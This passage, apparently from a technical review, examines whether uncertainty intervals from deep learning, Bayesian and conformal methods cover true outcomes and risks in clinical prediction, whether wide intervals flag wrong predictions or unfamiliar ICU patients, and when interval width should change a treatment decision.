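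*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) was the first large study of coverage for these methods on real data. It used each method to produce 95% intervals for the outcome in nine standard regression datasets. Averaged over the datasets, coverage exceeded 95% for Gaussian processes and for two kinds of variational network, one Bayesian throughout and the other only in its last layer. Linear regression's coverage was within sampling error of 95%. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout fell well short, and their coverage varied widely between datasets.

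Part of that shortfall comes from how Kompa and colleagues built the intervals. For the ensemble, they trained 40 networks and kept the middle 95% of their predictions. They did the same with 200 dropout predictions. Such a range represents uncertainty about the average outcome of similar patients, but leaves out how much individual outcomes vary around it.

Suppose the blood pressures of patients with the same predictors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg around their average, and the model's uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. The 95% interval for the average is then the prediction plus or minus 5.9 mmHg. It contains the true average 95% of the time but a new patient's blood pressure only 43% of the time. More training data would narrow the interval, so it would contain the new patient's blood pressure even less often. A 95% interval for the new patient's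 blood pressure should be the prediction plus or minus 1.96 × √(3² + 10²), or 20.5 mmHg.

The results therefore do not show that ensembles and dropout misjudge the average, which corresponds to a patient's risk. The evidence that they do comes from a simulation by Ries and colleagues, which tested this directly. The nine tasks also did not include clinical risk prediction.

In later tests, intervals from ensembles and dropout covered outcomes much better. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. When the test data resembled the training data, 95% intervals from Bayesian neural networks, dropout and ensembles contained 96% of outcomes on average. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025), dropout intervals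 contained 94.7% of Californian house prices. How the interval is constructed seems to matter at least as much as which method is used.

Good coverage on one dataset does not guarantee good coverage on another. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that all the models it tested overestimated uncertainty on Californian house prices and underestimated it on a diabetes dataset. A hospital would therefore need to check coverage on its own patients.

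### Coverage after dataset shift

Kompa and colleagues also tested coverage on images that had been altered since training. For each image, they took the smallest set of labels whose probabilities added up to at least 95% and checked whether it contained the correct label. These sets do account for the unpredictability of the outcome, and ensembles were among the best methods in this test. On unaltered images, every method had high coverage.

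Kompa and colleagues then tested the methods on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity. Coverage fell as the corruption grew worse, even though the sets of labels became larger. They concluded that the methods were probably not good enough for high-stakes uses in which the data are likely to shift.

Lawal and colleagues designed more realistic shifts. They trained models on concrete up to a certain age and tested them on older concrete, and trained others on some engine faults and tested them on a new one. They also used air-quality sensor readings that ran from autumn into winter. Eleven of the 12 methods always gave an interval, and their average coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75. No method was consistently better than the others. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

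Choosing the Gaussian process kernel on the original data did not reliably improve coverage after the shift. Coverage changed by up to 0.47, in either direction, so a developer could not have known beforehand whether the choice would help.

Nobody can count the coverage of risk intervals after a shift in the same way, but the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues indicates how large the problem could be. With 10,000 training patients, the average range of a patient's predictions was 0.04 from sampling alone and 0.39 from all sources. If a patient's predictions are roughly normal, an interval 0.04 wide at their centre contains only about 16% of them. This is not a coverage figure, because the other models' predictions are not true risks, but a developer cannot know that the true risk lies within the narrower interval.

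### Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee coverage

In large samples, a Bayesian model with a fixed number of weights usually gives credible intervals with the right coverage, because its posterior approaches a normal distribution around the true weights and the prior stops mattering. This result is called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Jain and Bates used it to prove that the ratio of the bootstrap's epistemic uncertainty to the Bayesian figure approaches 1 as the sample grows. In their simulated logistic regression with one predictor, 100 bootstrap models and 100 posterior draws looked almost the same.

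The proof assumes that some set of weights gives every patient's true risk, which is doubtful for any clinical model. It also assumes that the data can identify that set, which is false for a neural network because different sets of weights can give identical predictions.

Gaussian processes need a different theory because they have no fixed list of weights. *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* (Hadji and Szabó, 2021) examines the common squared-exponential kernel in an idealised form of regression. The length scale is either chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood or given a prior, both of which are standard practice. For a large and representative class of functions, the resulting credible sets were overconfident, meaning they contained the true function less often than their stated level.

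As data accumulate, even the best method's worst-case error shrinks no faster than a rate that depends on how smooth the true function is. Maximising the marginal likelihood makes the credible set shrink faster than this by a logarithmic factor. The set eventually becomes smaller than the best method's error on the hardest functions, so it cannot reliably contain them.

The squared-exponential kernel assumes a very smooth function, so it gives little prior probability to a corner like the one at about age 40 in the CRASH data.

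Hadji and Szabó propose two repairs, either widening the set by a logarithmic factor or adding a logarithmic correction when estimating the length scale. They prove that each works under some further conditions on the true function. In simulations, they found the same failures and improvements in small samples, for both numerical and yes/no outcomes. The proofs concern sets meant to contain a whole function, so they do not give the coverage for any one patient. Not every Gaussian process is overconfident, since the one Ries and colleagues tested had too much coverage.

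### The price of making no assumptions

All these methods can fail if their assumptions are wrong, so a method without assumptions would be useful. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* calculates how wide such a method's risk intervals would have to be when predictors are continuous.

Suppose every patient's true risk is 0.5. For any number s between 0 and 1, the data would look the same if a random half of the patients had a risk of s and the other half a risk of 1 − s. A method that guarantees 95% coverage without assumptions must achieve it in that population too. The data don't show which half a patient is in, so the method's probabilities of including s and 1 − s must average at least 0.95. This holds for every s, so the interval must be at least 0.95 wide on average.

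A similar argument applies to populations in which everyone has some other risk t. For 95% coverage, the average width of the intervals must be at least 1 − 0.025/t when t is between 0.05 and 0.5, and at least 10t when t is below 0.05. For t above 0.5, the same bounds hold with 1 − t in place of t.

| True risk of every patient | Smallest possible average width |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.07 | 0.64 |
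| 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |

These formulas do not include the number of patients, so more records would not narrow the intervals. If everyone had the same risk as the 54-year-old with a head injury, 0.59, the minimum width would be 0.94. The CRASH interval is only 0.22 wide, but it relies on the assumptions of logistic regression.

The result does not apply when many patients share exactly the same predictor values, because a developer can then estimate each group's risk by counting its outcomes, without assuming anything about how risk varies between groups.

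### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* avoids these assumptions by guaranteeing the coverage of outcomes instead of risks. It can be added to any model. In the simplest version, called *split* conformal prediction, a developer who wants 90% intervals for a numerical outcome takes four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of n other patients, the *calibration set*, and record the size of each error.
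3. Sort the errors and find the one ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Give each new patient an interval that extends by that amount on either side of the prediction.

With 99 calibration patients, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model makes larger errors and so gives wider intervals. The margin of 17.7 points in the student burnout study came from the same kind of calculation.

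The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. Coverage could be 95% for the 80% of patients with common characteristics and only 70% for the other 20%, and the average would still be 90%. Kompa and colleagues note that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for every combination of predictor values. Under a mild shift, Lawal and colleagues found that coverage in the worst-covered subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

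For yes/no outcomes, a method can meet the coverage guarantee and still be almost useless. In GUSTO-I, 7% of the heart-attack patients died. Predicting "will survive" for everyone would meet a 90% target, with 93% coverage, but would miss every death. Developers can require 90% coverage among deaths and among survivors separately, but then the prediction for many patients would be "either".

Outcome coverage cannot provide a narrow risk interval either. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* also proves that, when predictors are continuous, any assumption-free 95% interval for the risk must contain the outcome at least 95% of the time. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, at least 95% of these intervals must include 0 or 1.

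Exchangeability fails when a hospital's patients differ from those in the calibration set. *Weighted* conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration patients whose characteristics are more common in the new population. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and if patients with the same predictors have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. When Lawal and colleagues tested the method under severe shifts, it gave no finite interval for 85% of cases on average. A few samples of old concrete did get finite intervals, but only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. Giving no finite interval is reasonable when the calibration data contain no information about the new cases, but a hospital could hardly use a model that did this for most of its patients.

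Weights also cannot correct for a change in outcomes among people with the same predictors. Heart disease risk in England fell in this way between 1998 and 2015, and a method that compares only predictors would not detect the fall.

### Recalibrating Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

Split conformal prediction gives every patient the same margin, so it discards a Gaussian process's or an ensemble's estimates of which patients are harder to predict. Developers can keep this information by dividing each calibration patient's error by the model's standard deviation for that patient. If 95% of the errors are within 2.6 standard deviations, instead of the 1.96 that a normal distribution implies, the developer makes every interval a third wider. An unusual patient still gets a wider interval than a typical one, and coverage averages at least 95%. Lawal and colleagues tested several conformal methods,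 including a conformal Gaussian process, and these covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset when the data had not shifted.

Recalibration can also compensate for a bad prior. *Position* (2025), which argues that Bayesian intervals are not automatically reliable, simulated a linear regression with 20 weights and only 30 observations. When the prior conflicted with the data, the ordinary intervals contained too few of the 300 test outcomes. Recalibrating on 30 further observations widened the intervals, which improved their coverage. The intervals narrowed again as the conflict decreased.

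Gibson's method recalibrates a bootstrap that, like Jain and Bates's, gives each patient a random weight. Lowering a parameter, α, makes the weights vary more and the intervals wider. With a large dataset, cutting α from 1 to 0.25 roughly doubles the width. Gibson chooses the α that gives the best coverage, or the best average probability for the true outcomes, on data held back from training. To avoid retraining the model for every set of weights, the method uses a straight-line approximation to estimate how each set would shift the fitted model.

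The results are mixed. According to the text, a Bayesian neural network's intervals covered only about 55% of outcomes, but in the results table both methods average 86% across ten test functions, with a target of 90%. The new method's coverage ranged from 70% to 97.5% on individual functions. On the house prices, with a target of 95%, dropout's intervals contained 94.7% of outcomes and the bootstrap's contained 89.1%. Gibson calls the method conformal, but choosing α on held-out data does not by itself provide the guarantee that comes from ranking errors, and Gibson leaves finite-sample guarantees to future work.

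All these corrections need observed outcomes that an interval could reasonably contain. They are therefore useful for predicting blood glucose or length of stay, but not for a risk of death, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and an interval that had to contain it would usually have to include both.

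## Do wide intervals reveal wrong predictions and unfamiliar patients?

Nobody can check how often risk intervals contain real patients' true risks, so studies of health records usually judge uncertainty estimates in two other ways. *Error detection* tests whether a model's predictions are more uncertain for patients it classifies wrongly. *Out-of-distribution detection* tests whether they are more uncertain for patients unlike those in the development data. In these studies, some Bayesian neural networks gave more uncertain predictions when they were wrong, but almost no method reliably detected unfamiliar groups of patients.

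### What counts as a wrong prediction

A single outcome cannot show that a predicted risk was wrong. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 0.10, about ten will have the event, and a model that predicted 0.10 for all of them was right. To count errors, researchers pick a cut-off, often 0.5, classify patients with a predicted risk above it as having the event, and compare these classifications with the outcomes. The ten or so patients who had the event then count as errors, although no model with the same predictors could have done better.

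A model can pass this test without containing any useful information about its own uncertainty. If it is well calibrated, its error rate at a predicted risk r is the smaller of r and 1 − r, so errors are most common near 0.5. If the log-odds are equally uncertain for everyone, the standard deviation of the risk is also largest near 0.5, because it is roughly r(1 − r) times the standard deviation of the log-odds.

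Suppose half of a model's positive predictions are 0.6 and half are 0.9, and the log-odds always have a standard deviation of 0.5. The predictions of 0.6 then have a standard deviation of 0.12 on the risk scale and are wrong 40% of the time, while the predictions of 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.045 and are wrong 10% of the time. The average standard deviation is 0.105 for the wrong predictions and 0.075 for the correct ones. A doctor could have identified the doubtful predictions equally well from the predicted risks alone, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is.

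Accurate intervals can also fail to be wider where predictions are more often wrong. Suppose the data contain 10,000 patients of a common kind, half of whom have the outcome. Their estimated risk of 0.5 has a standard deviation of only 0.005, but half the yes-or-no predictions for them are wrong. The data contain only 20 patients of a rarer kind, whose estimated risk of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 5% of the predictions for them are wrong. The standard deviation is correctly ten times as large for the rarer patients, even though predictions for them are wrong a tenth as often.

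Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would help, but de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* that current methods cannot do this adequately for classification. They reviewed 53 studies, mostly of signals such as heart and brain recordings. They cite evidence that estimates of the two tend to rank cases in nearly the same order, and that high aleatoric uncertainty can stop a method from detecting epistemic uncertainty.

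### Six models of heart failure, diabetes and depression

Li and colleagues tested error detection on primary care records from across the UK. Their models used patients' past diagnoses, medications and ages to predict whether they would receive a first diagnosis of a disease in the next six months. The data covered 788,880 patients for heart failure (8.3% of whom received the diagnosis), 913,799 for diabetes (11.3%) and 1,453,012 for depression (16%). The test included only people with more than three years of records and at least ten different diagnosis codes, so it left out patients with sparse records, for whom a warning would be especially useful.

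All six models used the same network, BEHRT, to summarise each patient's history. Three were Bayesian networks, with distributions over the embeddings, the output layer or both. Two kept the network's weights fixed and put a Gaussian process on top, one with ordinary inducing points and one with KISS-GP. The sixth combined Bayesian embeddings with KISS-GP. The six models had almost the same AUROCs, at 0.93 to 0.95 for heart failure, 0.83 to 0.84 for diabetes and 0.77 to 0.78 for depression.

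Li and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each patient's prediction as the standard deviation of 30 predicted risks, and used a cut-off of 0.5 to decide which predictions were wrong. In the models with Bayesian embeddings, the standard deviation was larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. In the two models that had only a Gaussian process on top, it either showed no clear difference or was larger for correct predictions.

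For three models that showed the expected pattern, Li and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the standard deviations of the wrong and the correct predictions. A higher value means the two groups are more clearly separated.

| Model | Heart failure, "yes" | Heart failure, "no" | Diabetes, "yes" | Diabetes, "no" | Depression, "yes" | Depression, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian embeddings | 0.298 | 0.995 | 0.585 | 0.286 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
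| Bayesian embeddings and output layer | 0.360 | 0.224 | 0.427 | 0.311 | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Bayesian embeddings with KISS-GP | 0.330 | 0.867 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.279 |

If both sets of standard deviations were normally distributed with the same spread, a divergence of 0.995 would mean that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one 84% of the time. The figure would be 71% for a divergence of 0.298 and 54% for 0.009, compared with 50% by chance. So when one of these models predicted depression, its uncertainty gave a doctor almost no help in deciding whether the prediction was a false alarm.

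Li and colleagues link this failure to the models' weaker performance on depression. A simpler reason may be that the combined model generally avoided predicting depression risks above 0.8, so many of its positive predictions may have been only a little above 0.5. Whether such predictions are right is close to chance, and even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could not show which ones would be wrong.

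The poor results of the models with only a Gaussian process are also hard to interpret. A Gaussian process is most certain where the development data contain many similar patients, even if only half of them had the disease. Confidence in the predicted risk is reasonable there, but it will look like a failure in an error detection test. These models also left out all uncertainty about BEHRT's weights, which is a defect. The test cannot show whether the poor results come from this defect or from the reasonable confidence.

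Gaussian processes did better on another check, in which Li and colleagues plotted a calibration curve for each sample from a model's posterior. The curves should vary most at high predicted risks, because few patients had the diseases. For heart failure, the Bayesian networks' curves hardly varied there, while the combined model's curves spread out. The combined model was also the most accurate on high-confidence predictions, but it overestimated risk for all three diseases.

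Another way to test error detection is to remove the patients with the most uncertain predictions and see whether performance improves on the rest. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) did this with a Bayesian network that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. They trained it to be uncertain about deliberately damaged data, such as blurred X-rays and time-reversed records, and about patients whose X-ray and records seemed not to match. They report substantial gains over ordinary networks and other uncertainty methods.

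However, these gains provide little information about interval widths, because Lechuga López and colleagues ranked patients by the entropy of their average risk, which depends only on how close that average is to 0.5. Patients A and B from the earlier example had the same average risk, so they would have the same rank even though only B's risk was uncertain.

### Newborns, emergency admissions and a second database

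*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether models recognise unfamiliar patients. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, with 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. The study compared single networks, three kinds of ensemble (including a bootstrapped one), Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network and logistic regression. It also tried Gaussian processes, but these could not handle the full dataset and did not reach useful solutions on parts of it.

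For comparison, the study included two methods that do not predict death and only learn what the development patients look like. One was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unusual patients' data badly, so a large error suggests that a patient is unfamiliar.

Ulmer and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the method assigned higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient than to a randomly chosen familiar one. They created unfamiliar patients in three ways.

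First, they multiplied one measurement by between 10 and 10,000, as a faulty device or typing error might. Most models became *more* confident as the value became more extreme, and their AUROCs fell far below 0.5. The exceptions were the autoencoder, the other comparison method, the variational network and an ensemble trained to keep its members different. The variational network predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

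They also removed whole groups of patients from the development data and tested whether the models later flagged these patients as unfamiliar. In MIMIC-III, every method, including the autoencoder, failed for every group except newborns, who differed significantly from the other patients on 70% of the features.

Emergency admissions made up 87% of the MIMIC-III patients. When models were developed only on planned admissions, most predicted deaths among emergency patients with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with about 0.85 for the whole population. These models' uncertainty barely distinguished the emergency patients from familiar ones.

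Finally, they applied models developed on one database to patients from the other. The autoencoder and the other comparison method were best at recognising these patients as unfamiliar. A few of the prediction models did reasonably well going from MIMIC-III to eICU, but not from eICU to MIMIC-III. Failing to recognise the patients may have done little harm here, because most of the models ranked patients about as well on the other database as on their own. A patient can be unfamiliar and still receive a good prediction, so this test, like error detection, doesn't measure whether the risk is right.

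### Why a network can be certain far from its data

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, explain why networks can be so confident about corrupted measurements. In a network whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero, the log-odds are linear within each of a finite number of regions of predictor values. If one predictor keeps growing, the patient eventually enters a region and never leaves it. The log-odds then change linearly towards plus or minus infinity, and the risk approaches 1 or 0. The proof requires the predictor to affect the log-odds in that last region, which Ulmer and Cinà expect in most cases.

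Using several networks does not remove the problem. As a value becomes more extreme, each network's predicted risk approaches 0 or 1, so the disagreement between networks levels off. If they all approach the same risk, their disagreement falls to zero.

An invented Bayesian model shows this happening. Its log-odds are wx, where x is the predictor and the posterior for the weight w has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25:

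| Predictor value x | Standard deviation of the log-odds | 95% interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.994 to 1.000 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 1.000 to 1.000 |

The model's uncertainty about the log-odds grows 30-fold, but its interval for the risk shrinks to almost nothing because every plausible value of w is positive. If the data had left the sign of w unclear, some draws would give a risk near 0 and others near 1, and the interval would be wide.

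A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel returns to its prior far from the data, instead of extending a linear trend. If the prior for the log-odds has mean 0 and variance 1, any patient far enough from the data gets a 95% interval for risk of 0.12 to 0.88.

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared the two behaviours, first on two simulated, well-separated clusters of points, one for each class. The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, so even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave confident predictions in places with no data.

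Liu and colleagues then trained models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and tested them on artificial images made by moving along the line from a zero to a one and past both ends. All the methods were uncertain halfway between the two digits, but only the Gaussian process was uncertain beyond the ends. However, dropout was much more uncertain about the unfamiliar digits 2 to 9 than about zeros and ones.

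They also proved that a Gaussian process's predicted probability approaches 0.5 as a case's similarity to the data approaches zero. This result depends on the prior mean being zero. If the prior is instead centred on the 7% death rate in GUSTO-I, as in the earlier example, a very unfamiliar patient gets an average risk of about 0.10. That patient has lower entropy, the measure of uncertainty Liu and colleagues used, than a familiar patient with a risk of 0.5, but the wide risk interval would still be a warning.

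### How learned features lose the distance

Deep kernel learning can recognise an unfamiliar patient only if the network gives that patient different features from familiar ones, and training does not ensure that it will. If blood potassium did not help to predict the outcome among the development patients, the features may not reflect it, and a patient with a potassium level never seen before will then look like a familiar one. Liu and colleagues cite work that calls this problem *feature collapse*.

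One remedy is to limit how far the network g can shrink or stretch the distance between two patients:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \ \le\ \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \ \le\ b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < a \le b.$$

The lower limit prevents collapse. Many networks consist of layers that each add a change to their input. If that change can stretch distances by at most a factor c below 1, each layer preserves at least 1 − c of the distance between two patients. But this guarantee can be weak. With c = 0.5 and four layers, two patients who start eight units apart may end up only 0.5 apart. A kernel with a length scale of 1 then gives them a correlation of 0.88, which means the model treats them as very similar.

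In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) compared a network of this kind with a Gaussian process on top, called SNGP, to an ensemble. Both predicted deaths in MIMIC-III equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but SNGP was better at recognising unfamiliar patients. Lindenmeyer and colleagues created these patients by replacing parts of real records with random numbers or randomly selected entries. They note that real distances between patients may be impossible to define, since an odd heart rate reading and an unexpected drug do not matter equally.

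In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023; journal version 2025), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná ran a larger test with more realistic groups, using 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The deep-kernel Gaussian process they tested, DUE, limits distances as described above. The table gives the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar patients. The network's own confidence is the higher of its probabilities for death and survival. In each pair, the first figure is for methods developed on eICU and the second for those developed on MIMIC-IV.

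| Unfamiliar patients | One ordinary network's confidence | DUE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the other database | 0.51, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.98 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| One measurement multiplied by 10 | 0.41, 0.46 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| One measurement multiplied by 1,000 | 0.14, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Aged 70 or under, when all development patients were older | 0.46, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.57 |

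As theory predicts, the ordinary network became more confident as the corruption grew, while the Gaussian process became less confident. A transformer, a network that weighs each input against the others, was less overconfident than the ordinary network but still somewhat overconfident. The autoencoder, which does not predict risk, did at least as well as the Gaussian process in every row. The methods could recognise only some groups of unfamiliar real patients. For example, when the development patients had all started in a cardiovascular intensive care unit, the autoencoder scored 0.79 on patients from other units and DUE scored 0.60.

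No method in the benchmark recognised the younger patients much better than chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the groups may overlap. A 60-year-old and an 80-year-old in intensive care can have similar vital signs and blood tests, so their data may not look unfamiliar even if the same values imply different risks. A distance-based kernel can't detect that difference in risk, however well the network preserves distances.

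Some developers now measure how unfamiliar a patient is separately from the patient's risk. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a model that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. Its developers trained an autoencoder on each hospital's data to score how much a new patient differs from that hospital's patients. The score can identify unfamiliar patients without using the risk interval, but it does not measure how far the predicted risk might be from the true risk.

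## Should a wide interval change the decision for a patient?

A doctor who must decide today whether to treat a patient should go by the patient's mean risk and can ignore the width of the interval around it. This is a standard result of decision theory, and it mostly holds. The width matters when the doctor can wait, order a test or get a second estimate.

### Deciding today

A decision threshold reflects how someone weighs the harm of missing a disease against the harm of an unnecessary procedure. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the procedure is worthwhile at risks above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

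The same reasoning gives a formula for any threshold t. Count the benefit of treating a patient who would have had the outcome as 1. Treating a patient who would not have had it then costs t/(1−t), which is 1/9 when t is 0.10. A patient with risk r is the first kind with probability r, so the expected benefit of treating is

$$r - (1-r)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{r-t}{1-t}.$$

This is linear in r, so averaging over the risk distribution gives (m−t)/(1−t), where m is the mean risk. Two patients with the same mean get the same answer, however wide their intervals are.

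Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make this argument about whole models. They describe a statistician who has to catch a train and can take one of two buses. One has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician still has to take a bus, and the first is the better bet.

They then apply it to a hypothetical model for high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 0.10, using the model instead of taking biopsies from everyone would spare 9 in 100 men a biopsy, with no net loss from missed cancers. The confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. Showing a significant gain at that threshold would take four or five times as many men, and at a threshold of 0.05 even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Requiring statistical significance would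 therefore keep useful models out of clinics for years.

The argument assumes that the mean is right, but the mean can itself depend on how uncertain the prediction is. Riley and colleagues describe a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005 and an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. They suggest that an 85-year-old with other illnesses might accept this as low, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the upper end. This is partly because the younger man has more to lose from a missed cancer, so his threshold is lower. But the printed 0.005 may also be too low for both of them. If it is the median and the log-odds are normally distributed with the spread that the interval implies, the mean risk is about 0.010, twice as high. A calculator that printed the mean would account for this without showing an interval.

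### What it is worth to learn the risk

Suppose the threshold is 0.10. Patient C's risk is exactly 0.12. Patient D's is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.20, so the mean is also 0.12. Treating either patient now has an expected benefit of 0.02/0.90 = 0.022, so the doctor should treat both.

Suppose the doctor could learn the true risk first. For C, nothing changes. For D, half the time the risk is 0.20, and treatment has a benefit of 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. The other half of the time it is 0.04, and the doctor withholds a treatment that would do more harm than good, so the benefit is 0. The average is 0.056, so learning the risk first is worth 0.056 − 0.022 = 0.033. Across 1,000 patients like D, that would equal treating 33 more people who need it, with no additional unnecessary treatment. Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*, and it limits how much delay, cost and discomfort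 is acceptable to find out the true risk.

The value depends on where the interval lies as well as on its width. These figures assume a roughly normal risk distribution and the same threshold of 0.10:

| Mean risk | 95% interval | Benefit of treating now | Value of learning the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.111 | 0.0001 |
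| 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.00005 |

The widest interval in the table has the least value, because every plausible risk inside it leads to the same decision. A rule that sent patients for review if their interval was wider than, say, 0.3 would pick the last patient and skip the second. Decision flip rates are also high only near the threshold.

Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's risk distribution falls on each side of the threshold. They say that if the split is 60% to 40%, it may be worth getting more information. This is better than looking at width alone, but it ignores how far the risk might be from the threshold. A patient whose risk is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.15 has the same mean and 50–50 split as D, but learning that patient's risk is worth only 0.006, a sixth of the value for D.

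### A test on the patient answers a different question

A further test usually would not reveal which of D's two risks is right. Unless it would, we cannot conclude that D should have the test and C should not.

If D's interval is wide because the development sample was small, the uncertainty is about the model's weights. Only data on more patients can reduce it, and those data will not arrive in time to help D. A scan adds a predictor and puts the patient in a narrower group. Suppose a scan would split patients like C, whose risk is exactly 0.12, into two equal groups with risks of 0.02 and 0.22. The scan is then worth 0.044 for C, which is more than perfect knowledge of the current risk is worth for D. A test can help a patient with a very narrow interval a great deal and one with a wide interval only a little.

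The Gaussian process for sepsis at Duke is an exception, because a blood test could supply the missing values that caused the spread of risks. Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for a model's weights reflect uncertainty that further tests on the patient cannot resolve, although studies often use these intervals as if tests could.

For estimation uncertainty, the value of information matters mainly for decisions about research. Vickers and colleagues reach this conclusion for models. They argue that a doctor should use the model with the highest expected benefit now, and that researchers should collect more data if its lower confidence limit suggests a real possibility of harm. The value of collecting more data grows with the number of future patients. They also warn that people often call for more research to put off a decision, as with tobacco and pollution.

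### When the doctor has a second estimate

The width of the interval can properly change today's decision in one way. A doctor usually has other evidence besides the model, such as an older score, a local audit or a specialist's judgement, and how far to trust the model over that evidence depends on how precise the model is.

Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.12 and a local audit of similar patients gives 0.05. The audit's log-odds have a standard error of 0.4, and the errors in the two sources are unrelated. The usual way to combine them is to average the log-odds, giving each source a weight of one over its squared standard error:

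| Model's 95% interval | Standard error of model's log-odds | Combined risk | Decision at t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.11 | Treat |
| 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.06 | Do not treat |

The doctor still acts on a mean risk in both rows, which agrees with the argument from expected benefit, but the doctor needs to know the width to calculate that mean. Riley and colleagues make a looser version of this point, that a very uncertain prediction may justify relying on other information and clinical opinion instead of the model.

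If the interval includes only estimation uncertainty, it will be too narrow and the calculation will give the model too much weight. For the ovarian tumour models, the interval from 10,000 patients was about a tenth as wide as the range from all sources of uncertainty, so the weight could be about 100 times too large.

### A biopsy at 0.051 or 0.047

Riley and colleagues give an example in which allowing for uncertainty reverses a decision. A man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic regression puts his risk at 0.051, but bootstrap models give risks with a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.043, both below his threshold. Riley and colleagues call the bootstrap figure more accurate and compare it to the mean of a Bayesian posterior, but they do not test whether it is closer to his true risk.

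There are good reasons to doubt it. Averaging over uncertainty normally raises a low risk, as it did for the man with the printed risk of 0.005. For the man with the fitted risk of 0.051, the gap between the median and mean of the bootstrap predictions implies that their log-odds have a standard deviation of about 0.46. If the log-odds were spread evenly around the fitted value, his mean risk would be about 0.056. His actual mean is lower only because the bootstrap models are centred on a lower risk than the original model.

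Overfitting is a likely cause. Unpenalised logistic regression tends to overestimate the size of its weights in small samples, which makes predictions too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. Suppose it inflates the weights by 10% and a patient's true log-odds are 2.0 below the average. The original model will typically put them 2.2 below. The bootstrap treats the original model as the truth and inflates the weights by another 10%, so its models put the patient 2.42 below on average, further from the true value.

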